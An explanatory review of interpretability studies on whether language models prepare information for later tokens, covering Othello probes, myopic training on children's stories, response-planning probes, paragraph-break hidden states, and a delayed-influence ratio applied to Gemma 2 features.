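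To test how Othello models learn something new about the board, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned a model separately on 100 small datasets that randomly labelled each board 0 or 1. They then compared the fine-tuned models' labels for new sequences of moves. Because the labels were random, a model that learns in terms of boards should treat two different boards as unrelated. On a scale from 0 (doesn't distinguish the boards at all) to 1 (fully distinguishes them), the transformer scored 0.625 for boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves. All five architectures in the study showed a gap in this direction, meaning that the models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next.

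The same study also contains evidence that the transformer retains information about the rest of the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which colour held more squares with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. The answer depends on the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the next move.

### Why the useless squares are represented at all

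Rofin and colleagues explain this mixture by dividing occupied squares into useful and useless ones. A square is useful if flipping the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves.

Consider the right-hand end of one row, with Black to move, and ignore the rest of the board:

| d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | white | black | ? |

Black can play on e, which traps the white disc on f against the black disc on g. This is legal whatever the colour of h, and h is at the edge of the board, so Black can't trap it from the other side. The colour of h is therefore a useless feature for predicting Black's move. But after that move, e, f and g are all black. White can now play on d if h is white but not if it is black, so the feature becomes useful one token later, for predicting White's move.

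The team trained a six-layer transformer on about five million randomly generated games. Its probes represented each square from the point of view of the player about to move. At every layer, the probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The next table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the integrated influence of each gradient part. The units have no meaning of their own, so only comparisons matter.

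| Gradient part | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning accounts for the difference between the two groups. It clearly helps with useful squares, but its effect on useless squares is indistinguishable from zero. At the interval midpoints, its effect differs by 8.6 between the groups, slightly more than the combined difference of 8.3.

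The model still learns the useless squares because the other two parts are positive for them. The shared part has a midpoint of 6.4 and the pre-cached part only 1.8. This suggests that the model represents the colour of h mainly because the same weights compute colours where they matter, and less because it is preparing for White's reply. The shared part may include some preparation, though, since it also covers anything later tokens read from lower layers.

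Myopic training suggests a larger role for pre-caching than the pre-cached row does. A myopic Othello model trained less stably, performed worse and represented the board much less well than an ordinary one. The two results are compatible because myopic training removes preparation everywhere in the model, including any intermediate results it uses to work out the colours. The pre-cached row covers only the signal that passes through the place where the team measured the colour itself.

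### How far this explains the fragility

The explanation fits the 2025 results of Vafa and colleagues well. Boards with the same legal moves often differ in squares that are useless at that moment. If the model represents those squares weakly, its representations of the boards will be similar, and fine-tuning will tend to give the boards the same label. The model still represents the squares to some extent, so it can learn to count the discs of each colour. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the tendency to group boards by legal moves comes from direct learning.

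That conclusion combines measurements from different models. One team measured how well probes recover individual squares, and the other measured how models generalise after fine-tuning. Neither team removed the direct part during training to see whether the grouping disappeared. The account is plausible, but that test would make it much stronger.

The difference between useful and useless squares doesn't by itself explain the 2024 results, where the outcome depended on the training data. Rofin and colleagues trained on random games, and Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on synthetic games was almost perfectly coherent. They reported failure in the model trained on tournament games. Tournament players choose good moves, so a model may be able to predict them from familiar patterns without keeping track of the whole board.

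A model can represent some squares weakly and still play almost perfectly. A weak representation at one token need not cause a mistake at the next, because the full list of moves remains available to every later column. When the colour of h starts to matter, the model may be able to work it out again from that list, without relying on what an earlier column stored.

### Limits and cost

The Othello figures come from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't measure how much the results would vary with another random seed. The team also measured influence for only the sixteen central squares and at every fourth move, from the 4th to the 56th. These squares may not be typical, since the game starts in the middle and discs there can change colour many times, whereas a disc in a corner never does.

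The results for individual squares were noisy and changed over the course of a game. Direct learning seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching in later moves, but Rofin and colleagues say this needs more experiments.

The method also covers only features that lie along a single direction in the residual stream. If a model represents a feature in a more complicated way, a linear probe may miss it, which would leave no direction to follow. And because the direction comes from the finished model, the method can't explain a feature that forms midway through training and later disappears.

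The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the amount of computation it needs. It requires a complete second training run, with extra backward passes at every step for each place and feature. Even for a six-layer Othello model, covering the whole board would have taken too much computation. Rofin and colleagues also applied the method to a four-layer model trained on children's stories, but they could not repeat the training of a large language model, so for Google's Gemma 2 they worked only with the finished weights.

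## Are grammar and the course of a text prepared in advance?

Rofin and colleagues used their four-layer model of children's stories to test whether a model trained on ordinary prose needs pre-caching, and for which properties of the text. For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from reading or altering hidden states where preparation seems likely, such as at the end of the prompt, a paragraph break or a full stop.

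### Grammar and story position in a small model

The training text was TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. The team trained ordinary and myopic models on a random 64-token excerpt from each story, with ten random seeds. They then studied 21 features. Twenty were grammatical labels assigned by an automatic parser: the ten most common parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and the ten most common dependency tags, which give a word's role in its sentence, such as subject.

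The last feature was how far into the story a token is, from 0 for the story's first token to 1 for its last. Because the excerpts start at random places, a model can't find this position by counting tokens and has to estimate it from the content, such as a character's first appearance or a happy ending. The feature also measures how much of the story is still to come, since a value of 0.9 means that a tenth is left.

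The myopic models' loss was 0.76 higher than the ordinary models', so they gave the actual next token less than half the probability that the ordinary models did, on geometric average. The gap appeared very early in training.

Little of this gap seems to come from grammar, since probes recovered nearly all the features about equally well from both kinds of model. The team also split the training signal for each feature by route, such as direct learning or pre-caching, and measured each route's influence at tokens 30 to 39 of the excerpts. For parts of speech and dependency tags, direct learning had more influence than pre-caching in all four layers (p < 10⁻⁷). Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching.

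This makes sense because most grammatical labels help the model predict the next word. For example, the word after the adjective "little" is probably a noun, so a model that recognises adjectives predicts it better. Later tokens can then reuse the same label.

But the twenty labels only describe the word at the current token, and some grammar spans a longer distance. In "The toys in the big red box were", knowing at "big" that the sentence still lacks its main verb hardly helps predict the next word, "red". That knowledge becomes useful at "box", where the next word is the verb. None of the twenty labels captures this information, which resembles the depth of an open bracket.

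The result was different for story position, where direct learning had more influence than pre-caching in layer 1, less in layers 2 and 3, and only slightly more in layer 4 (p = 0.049). Pre-caching started to affect the feature at a recognisable point during training, which the team takes as a hint that a circuit involving it was forming.

One possible reason is that position in the story matters most at a few tokens, such as the end of a sentence, where it affects whether the story stops. It hardly matters in the middle of a phrase like "the little dog". A model could benefit from keeping a running estimate of the position at ordinary tokens and using it when a sentence ends. This is a guess, since Rofin and colleagues did not trace the circuit.

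The evidence for preparation here comes from a single feature. The comparison also leaves out circuit sharing, which may have contributed more than either of the other routes. The p-values are probably too small, because they seem to treat ten neighbouring tokens in the same model as independent measurements.

The experiment also doesn't explain most of the loss gap. The myopic models were much worse at prediction than ordinary models, yet nearly all the features the team measured were about as easy to read from both. Rofin and colleagues say that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but their evidence is prediction loss, not the coherence of the models' stories.

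### A much larger gap than in GPT-2

The gap of 0.76 is about six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It also doesn't fit their finding that the gap grows with model size, since the TinyStories models are far smaller than GPT-2. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Web passages that answer search questions | Children's stories by GPT-4 |
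| Model | 124 million parameters | 4 layers, with about 0.8 million parameters besides the token vectors |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million, one pass | 256,000, about four passes |
| Where myopic training blocks the gradient | Before the key and value weights | After the key and value weights |
| Ordinary model's loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic model's loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Neither team varied these differences one at a time, so the two papers don't show how much of the larger gap comes from the text, the model, the amount of training or how the gradient was blocked. Training one architecture on both kinds of text, with both ways of blocking the gradient, would separate some of these causes.

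### Reading the length of a reply from the prompt

If a small model can estimate how much of a story is left, a larger one might represent the length of its reply before writing the first word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a reply from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt:

- the number of tokens in the reply
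- the number of steps in the solution to a math problem
- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it chooses in a multiple-choice question, after first giving an explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether it correctly accepts or doubts a factual statement.

The main tests used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, which had no chat training. For length and number of steps, the table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the four models in each group. A correlation of 1 means the probe ranked the replies in the correct order, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the true order.

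| Property | Test questions | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Same dataset as in training | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| Reply length | Different dataset | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Solution steps | Same dataset as in training | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| Solution steps | Different dataset | 0.47 to 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.66 |

For the other four properties, the baseline was random guessing, which the probes beat. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the reply, but random guessing is a weak baseline for a claim about planning. For example, one prompt asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem. Anyone could guess that the reply will be longer than the reply to a question about the capital of France. The hidden states represent the question, so a probe can learn to make the same guess even if the model has not determined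 a length in advance. A better baseline would be a predictor given only the text of the prompt.

If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting French. To exclude such cases, Dong and colleagues count something as planning only if the next token doesn't already reveal it, which is why they had the models explain before choosing an option. This prevents a probe from relying on the first token of the reply, but it can still use clues in the prompt. Testing on a different dataset doesn't remove those clues, because open questions tend to get long replies in any dataset.

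The correlations may also overstate how much the prompt alone reveals. To get more data, the team cut replies off at random points and added the hidden states from those points, with new labels to match. These states reflect what the model has already written as well as the prompt.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their replies and to name the animal they would choose. The base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and the chat models did only slightly better. The team concludes that models encode more about their plans than they can report. But the probes were trained on many replies labeled with the true length or animal, so some of their advantage may come from that training rather than from anything the model represents as a plan.

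Probe accuracy for the animal and for the correctness of an answer was high at the start of a reply, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a global plan, followed by a focus on local wording and then a clearer plan. The model may still have access to the information during the dip, because later tokens can read the prompt's hidden states through attention and don't need copies of their own.

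Larger models generally gave better probe results than smaller ones in the same family. The study left for future work whether changing these hidden states would change the reply, so the results don't show that the models use the information. They also don't show that the models prepare it for later use, because the study did not examine how training produced it.

### What the token at a paragraph break holds

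A paragraph break is often a single token, at which the model has to compute how to continue. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) found that copying this token's hidden state into another context transfers information about the next paragraph. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) compared the transferred information with several baselines.

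They used texts written by Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, and turned the hidden state at each paragraph break into a paragraph in two ways. In the first, they copied the state at every layer into a prompt that contained only a paragraph break and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the outputs of the last twelve layers to a vector that represents the next paragraph. A separate model, SONAR, converted this vector into text.

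In the lowest baseline, the model continued from the blank prompt without the copied state. In the middle baseline, it also received the first five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. In the highest, it wrote the paragraph again from the full earlier text. The team measured similarity by converting each text to a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, where a score of 1 means they are identical. GPT-4o-mini judged the subject and details.

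| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity to the original | At least a related subject | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | not stated |
| First tokens of the original | 0.50 (five tokens) | 51% (ten tokens) | 17% (five tokens) |
| Copied hidden state | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

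The hidden state was therefore roughly as useful as the first five tokens of the paragraph. It usually gave a good idea of the subject but few specifics. One original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the copied state produced a template for a conference report, with placeholders for the year, place and field.

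These baselines don't rule out that the hidden state only summarises the earlier text. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, so such a summary would help to predict the next paragraph. A baseline given the previous paragraph's subject but no hidden state would show how much of the result the shared subject explains.

The team's experiment with changes of topic comes closer to answering this. Using Google's Gemma 2 9B, they took 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and copied hidden states from tokens near the break. Text generated from these states had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. The state at the break therefore contains more than a summary of the previous paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude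 that the model is relatively myopic and mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

But the method could miss earlier preparation. A state from the middle of the blockchain paragraph will lead the model to continue writing about blockchain, even if it also contains information about Mayan architecture. The model also may not need to prepare early. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics, so the model could look up the second one when it reached the break.

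To test whether the break token itself brings up the next topic, the team replaced other tokens near the break with paragraph breaks. Five tokens before the real break, this gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.12 before the break without replacement. But the two experiments may not be directly comparable, because their results at the real break also differ (0.62 and 0.48). The effect varied a lot between tokens, and the team concludes that a break can trigger a plan in some cases but not generally.

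Pochinkov and colleagues also combined the lower layers of one hidden state with the upper layers of another. Both came from the break after a paragraph about cleaning a house, but one led to a paragraph on kidney disease and the other to one on monster trucks. In a model with 42 layers, swapping layers 25 to 35 changed the topic most. A model can therefore use the information at the break to choose what to write. The experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that information, because the blank prompt removes all the earlier text it could otherwise read. They say the causal role of these signals needs more research.

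Pre-caching also isn't needed to explain the results. The token after the break is the first word of the new paragraph, and knowing the topic helps to predict it. A model could therefore learn to represent the topic at the break just from being trained to predict that word, and then reuse the representation as a breadcrumb when predicting later tokens.

The team found much less evidence of a plan for a whole text. They trained another linear map to predict a text's outline from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Only 61% of the predicted outlines had a subject even loosely related to that of the real outline, and only 24% shared even minimal details with it. For a text about student loans, the map produced headings about school spending and then kept repeating "Increased Expenditure". Llama 3.2 3B may not plan whole texts, or it may plan them in a form that a linear map can't recover.

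### Punctuation as a store of earlier text

Models also seem to collect information about earlier text at tokens that mean little by themselves. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much context the hidden states at different kinds of token carry. They found a surprising amount at punctuation marks and determiners, such as "the", compared with other kinds of token. The measurement doesn't show whether the model uses this information.

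*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests more directly whether a model uses stored information, by setting hidden states to zero while the model answers questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, zeroing almost everything except full stops and question marks left performance high, while zeroing only those tokens made it fall dramatically. The punctuation tokens in those layers therefore held all the information the model needed to answer, and it could not answer well without them.

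The newer models in the study did not share this pattern. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. GPT-2 is several years older, so current models may not rely on punctuation as heavily as it does.

Zeroing is also a crude test because an all-zero state never occurs in normal use, so part of the drop could come from the disruption rather than the missing information. Replacing each state with its average would disturb the model less.

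Even if a model stores information at full stops, it may not have learned to do so to help predict tokens beyond the next one. The token after a full stop usually begins a new sentence, and a summary of the text so far helps predict that token. Myopic training could test this explanation. If myopic models stored as much at full stops as ordinary models do, predicting the next token would be enough to explain the storage. If they stored much less, that would suggest pre-caching.

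## How is influence on later tokens measured in a finished model?

Tracing a feature through training requires repeating the training run exactly, which is impractical for a large language model. For Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at one token in the finished model and measured how much the model's predictions changed, both for the next token and for the tokens after that.

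### The delayed-influence ratio

Suppose a feature *w* is active at token *i* of a text. The model reads the text twice, once normally and once with *w* removed from the residual stream at token *i*, at one chosen layer. Let *d*ⱼ be the KL divergence between the two predictions of token *j*. The delayed-influence ratio is

*Q*(*w*) = (*d*ᵢ₊₂ + *d*ᵢ₊₃ + …) / *d*ᵢ₊₁

The text is the same both times, so a later prediction can change only if later columns receive something different from column *i* through attention.

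Suppose that removing a feature gives a divergence of 0.02 for the next token and a total of 0.50 for the tokens after it. *Q* is then 0.50 / 0.02 = 25.

An ablation test that measures only the effect on the next token would miss most of this influence. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, each test text ends at the token where the feature is most active, so there are no later predictions to compare. Removing features with a clear meaning changed the score of their main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing other features of the same size, as a control, changed it by 0.02 to 0.12. Rofin and colleagues describe no such control for *Q*, though one would be useful because any disturbance to a hidden state might change later predictions a little.

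### From the ratio to the training signal

Rofin and colleagues argue that *Q* approximates the pre-cached influence on a feature divided by the direct influence. To see why, imagine a training checkpoint that is identical to the finished model except that the feature is missing at token *i*. The next training step would push the weights to restore it, and part of that push would come from the error at the next token and part from later errors. The argument has four steps:

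1. The direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient both reach the weights through the residual vector *r* at the chosen place. By the chain rule, each part combines how the weights affect *r*, which is the same for both, with how *r* affects the loss. Call this second factor *g*₁ for the loss at the next token and *g*₂ for the summed loss at later tokens.
2. Each influence also depends on how the weights affect the feature's strength, which is again the same for both. If we treat everything they have in common as a single number, it cancels when we divide one influence by the other. This leaves ⟨Δ, *g*₂⟩ / ⟨Δ, *g*₁⟩, where Δ is the change that the ablation makes to *r*.
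3. To a first approximation, ⟨Δ, *g*⟩ is the amount by which the ablation raises the loss.
4. If the finished model's probabilities match the true ones, the expected rise in loss at a token equals the KL divergence between the original and the changed prediction. The ratio of the two rises is then *Q*(*w*).

The common factor in step 2 is a matrix. It cancels exactly if it only stretches or shrinks the feature's direction, but in a real network it may also turn that direction. The two influences could then differ from what we would infer from *Q*, even if the other steps hold.

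The approximation in step 3 is meant for small changes, and removing a feature completely may be a large one, but the approximation may still work reasonably well in a ratio. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the change, so the first-order estimate is about twice the true rise. This error affects both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives some support for this quadratic relationship. Across 303 feature ablations in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a quadratic formula ranked the resulting KL divergences almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.997. But *Q* also depends on the sizes of the effects, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

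No real model satisfies step 4 perfectly. Removing a feature can improve the prediction at some tokens. The feature's influence through those tokens would be negative, but a KL divergence is never negative, so *Q* counts any change to a later prediction as if the feature had been helping.

Rofin and colleagues also stress that the result applies only near the finished model. Suppose a feature first formed because it helped predict the next token, and other parts of the model later learned to make the same prediction without it. Removing the feature from the finished model would then hardly affect its prediction of the next token, so *Q* could be high even though direct learning had produced the feature.

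### What makes the ratio large

The ratio depends heavily on its denominator. These invented cases show how different effects can all give a *Q* well above 1:

| Effect of removing the feature | Divergence at the next token | Total divergence at later tokens | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some change at the next token | 0.02 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Almost no change at the next token | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
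| The same change at all ten tokens | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |

In the first two cases, the feature has exactly the same effect on later tokens. The second case's *Q* of 5,000 is 200 times higher only because the next prediction changed less, so it doesn't mean that the model prepared 200 times as much.

The denominator can be tiny because the next token is easy to predict. Suppose removing a feature divides the odds of the correct token by ten, both at the next token and at one later token. If the model was 99.99% sure of the next token, its confidence falls to about 99.9% and the divergence is only 0.0007. If it was 50% sure of the later token, its confidence falls to about 9% and the divergence is 0.55. *Q* is then more than 800, even though the feature supports both predictions equally strongly and could be an ordinary breadcrumb.

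The third case shows that a *Q* of 1 is not a natural dividing line between direct and pre-cached features. A feature that matters equally for all ten predictions gets a 9 because nine of the ten come after the first. The same feature would score higher with a longer window.

Rofin and colleagues studied 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder for layer 15 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using a window of ten tokens. For each feature, they collected varied texts that activate it strongly, removed the feature at the token where it was most active in each text, and calculated *Q*. They then averaged *Q* across the texts.

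Such an average can depend on very few texts. Suppose nine of ten texts have a divergence of 0.10 at the next token and 0.10 afterwards, so that *Q* is 1 in each. If the tenth has divergences of 0.0001 and 0.50, its *Q* is 5,000, and the average across the ten is about 501. Summing the divergences across all ten texts before dividing gives about 1.6, and the median *Q* is 1. A feature could therefore have an average of 501 even if, in nearly every text, it affects the next token as much as all later ones together.

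The team dropped features with little overall effect (an average total divergence below 0.05), which left 14,565. A feature can pass this filter and still have a tiny denominator, as the 5,000 case in the table easily would. The reported scores run from 0.002 to 13,710.8, and the highest may be so large mostly because the next tokens hardly changed.

The ten-token window can also make *Q* too low. In the Python list from earlier, the closing bracket comes twenty tokens after the opening one, so if we removed the depth label at the opening bracket, the window would miss the effect on the closing bracket. Ablating at layer 15 could also lower *Q*, because later tokens could still read the label from lower layers if the model had already computed it there.

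It is also not entirely clear what the ablation removed. Rofin and colleagues describe it in their main text as subtracting the feature's direction from the residual stream, but in the appendix as replacing the whole vector with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, with the feature set to zero. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, if the normal run used the original vector, the divergences would include the effects of reconstruction errors unrelated to the feature.

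### Later use does not establish origin

A high *Q* is direct evidence of delayed use. Removing the feature at that token changes the later predictions, so they depend on it, and in total they depend on it more strongly than the next prediction does. A high *Q* does not establish whether the model learned the feature for the sake of those later predictions.

Circuit sharing could also produce a high *Q*. If it produced the depth label at an opening bracket and later predictions depended on that label, removing the label would change those predictions much more than the prediction of the next token.

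*Q* can't measure circuit sharing because the shared part of the gradient doesn't pass through the place where the ablation happens. The ratio compares only direct learning with pre-caching. This could be a serious omission, since circuit sharing seemed to contribute more than pre-caching to the useless squares in Othello.

Researchers could check how well *Q* tracks a feature's origin in the small models, where they can calculate *Q* and also follow the feature's formation through training. Rofin and colleagues report no such comparison, but the score would be much more convincing in Gemma 2 if high-*Q* features in the small models turned out to have received most of their signal from errors on later tokens.

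### Measuring shared information without a probe

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) use a broader measure than *Q*, which removes one feature. They measure how much information the hidden states of the prefix (the text so far) share with the model's state at each later token. They don't use a probe, because its score could partly reflect what the probe itself had learned.

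Their method compresses the two sides separately:

1. One network reduces all the prefix's hidden states, except those in the last layer, to one of 256 codes. Another reduces the last-layer state at a later token, which determines the model's prediction there, to one of 64 codes.
2. Each network learns its codes together with a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original states from the code. Neither network learns to predict the later state from the prefix.
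3. The team runs the model on many texts and counts how often each prefix code *a* occurs with each later code *b*.

From these counts, they calculate the mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) )

The sum covers all pairs of codes. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help guess the other. If each side has two equally common codes, it is 1 bit when the codes on the two sides always match, about 0.53 bits when they match 90% of the time, and 0 when they match half the time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each result by the largest in the same comparison and interpret only the differences within that comparison.

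They first tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information. They assigned hidden states to 1,024 labels and varied how reliably one label predicted another. The method always ranked these cases correctly, even when 16 unrelated texts shared each label.

Real hidden states lose a lot in compression. In one task, the prefix contained 591,360 numbers on average, and a choice among 256 codes can hold at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 1. The code might discard information about a later token, so a low result doesn't show that the model failed to prepare.

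The team also argues that a probe's error can be misleading. If the target is always zero, a probe can predict it perfectly from any input, even though the input contains no information about it. This is a good reason to compare a probe with a baseline that never sees the hidden states, but not necessarily to avoid probes.

Mutual information between two states doesn't show whether the model uses the information they share. The states can be related simply because both depend on the same earlier words. Interventions can show whether the model uses the information. Of the models in *Where's the Plan?*, for example, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information about the coming rhyme.

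### The horizon depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sequences from an invented grammar. In the second, it received a graph's connections in random order and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The paths had four nodes in the short version and six in the long one, including nodes 1 and 2.

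In the grammar task, the prefix shared the most information with the state that produces the first new token. Ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that level. A larger model, with more than 300 million parameters, showed the same rapid fall.

Path-finding showed no such steady fall. On short paths, the prefix shared more information with the state for the second intermediate node than with the state for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. This would make sense because the goal in their graphs has only two neighbours, both on correct paths, while the start has at least four, including some that lead nowhere. It is therefore easier to find the node before the goal first, and then the node that connects it to the start.

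They conclude that models prepare further ahead when the task requires it. But the tasks differ in how much of the future the prefix reveals. The grammar usually allows several continuations, so even if a model prepared as much as possible, its hidden states might contain little information about a token ten places later. In path-finding, the graph leaves only two correct answers. The later states may share information with the prefix mainly because both reflect the same graph. Compressing the input tokens instead of the hidden states would show how much of this shared information the input alone can explain.

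Training also differed between the two tasks. In the grammar task, the model had to predict the next token throughout the sequence. In path-finding, the team counted only errors in the answer, so almost none of the columns in the list of connections were trained to predict the next token. Any useful computation that this training produced in those columns had to come from reducing errors in the answer, through either pre-caching or circuit sharing. The model could use those columns entirely for preparation, whereas a model trained on ordinary text also has to predict the next token from each column.

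The team also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, not just the next. In the grammar task, this slowed the fall only slightly, though one might expect it to extend the horizon. On long paths, it spread the shared information a little more evenly across the nodes. Overall, they found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

### Information about paths the model did not choose

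Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy, which started at node 1 but never reached the goal. The paths shared no intermediate nodes. For graphs that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the information the prefix shared with the correct path the model didn't write to the information it shared with the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean the two amounts were equal.

| Task | Training | Unused correct path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
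|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The prefix therefore contained more information about the unused correct path in every case. The paths shared no intermediate nodes, so simple overlap with the model's chosen path can't explain this. The team calls the result branch awareness, meaning that the model keeps information about more than one valid continuation.

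The smaller ratios for long paths are hard to interpret. The team compressed each short path into a single code, but for long paths they measured the information shared with each node separately and took the average. Some of the drop may come from this change rather than from path length.

A model can also keep information about an alternative without weighing it up. If it works backwards from the goal, it will encounter both correct paths, because each of the goal's two neighbours lies on one of them. It may then follow one path without comparing the two, and information about the other would remain in its hidden states as a by-product of the search.

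## Is code prepared in advance more than prose?

Rofin and colleagues ranked 14,565 features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 by their delayed-influence ratio *Q*, which compares a feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. Nearly all the highest-scoring features relate to software, and so do most of the lowest-scoring ones. Code therefore seems to involve both features that mainly affect later predictions and features that affect almost only the next one.

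### Labelling features as formal

The team sorted thousands of features by subject using short descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the features of language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written these descriptions. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, then answered two yes-or-no questions about each description: whether the property described relates to "computer code, programming languages, or math", and whether it relates to "syntax or text structure". A feature counts as formal if either answer was yes.

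The label is therefore broader than code, since features for equations, commas or the start of a list could all count as formal. The labels also depend on the quality of the descriptions, because GPT-4.1-nano was not given the texts themselves. Some descriptions are too vague to classify with confidence. One on Neuronpedia, for a feature of the larger Gemma 2 9B, mentions only "specific types of content or categories in text, particularly in technical or academic contexts". Random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike, so they would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

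Rofin and colleagues chose their hypothesis after looking at the features with extreme scores, then tested it on the same set of features. The twenty or so examples they looked at could hardly produce a difference across 14,565 features, but a test on a different layer or model would be more convincing.

### Formal features at both extremes

The team modelled the scores in each group with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of *Q* follows a bell curve. The width of this curve, σ, was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others (95% confidence intervals).

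Because σ applies to logarithms, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the typical score by about 5.1 for formal features and 3.4 for the others. If the scores followed these curves exactly, about 16% of formal features and 6% of the others would differ from their group's median by more than a factor of ten. About 1 in 200 formal features and 1 in 5,500 of the others would differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

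The next table gives examples from both ends, along with some from a random sample of features that scored between 0.1 and 1.1.

| *Q* | What the feature responds to, according to its description |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | Annotations and metadata in code |
| 0.006 | French pronouns |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.013 | Compiler directives |
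| 0.109 | Identifiers or types in programming languages |
| 0.227 | Events and gatherings |
| 0.663 | Poverty and marginalised communities |
| 0.852 | Legal prohibitions and restrictions |
| 756.9 | Colons or punctuation marks |
| 1,202.1 | Function calls |
| 1,853.5 | Software licences and permissions |
| 3,308.5 | Code structure and control flow |
| 13,710.8 | Class and method definitions |

Seven of the ten lowest-scoring features concern code, interfaces or structured data. The other three concern French pronouns, the article "An", and articles and determiners in general. Only two of the ten randomly sampled features involve programming.

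The feature for "An" scores low because it mainly helps predict the next word, which has to begin with a vowel sound. Once the text contains that word, say "orange", the model can use it directly to predict later tokens and has little need for the article. The same may be true of the C compiler directive `#pragma`, which only a few words can follow.

A class definition works differently. Take the start of a small Python class:

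`class Circle:`
`    def area(self):`

After the name `Circle`, the next token is almost certainly a colon or an opening bracket. Knowing that a class has begun becomes useful again a few tokens later, because a function inside a class usually takes `self` as its first argument. Removing this information at `Circle` could therefore leave the next prediction almost unchanged but make `self` less likely later. This example is only an illustration, since Rofin and colleagues did not trace what the model does with the feature that scored 13,710.8.

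Ten features scored above 750, too many to fit the log-normal curve. If the median lies anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1, even the wider curve would put fewer than one of the 14,565 features that high. This supports the suspicion that tiny denominators inflated some of the highest scores. The difference in width between the curves is better evidence than the top of the ranking because it reflects thousands of features.

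The wider distribution puts more formal features at both the direct and delayed ends, so "code is pre-cached" is too simple a summary of this result. That claim would need formal features to have a higher *Q* on average, and the paper gives no figure for this. It plots features about code or math separately from those about syntax or text structure, but gives a numerical spread only for the combined group, so we can't tell from the 1.63 how much of the effect belongs to code itself.

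Rofin and colleagues think that formal tasks need pre-caching because the model has to imitate a formal device, such as the parser that turns code into a tree. That could explain the high scores, but not the low ones.

### Does this contradict the finding about grammar?

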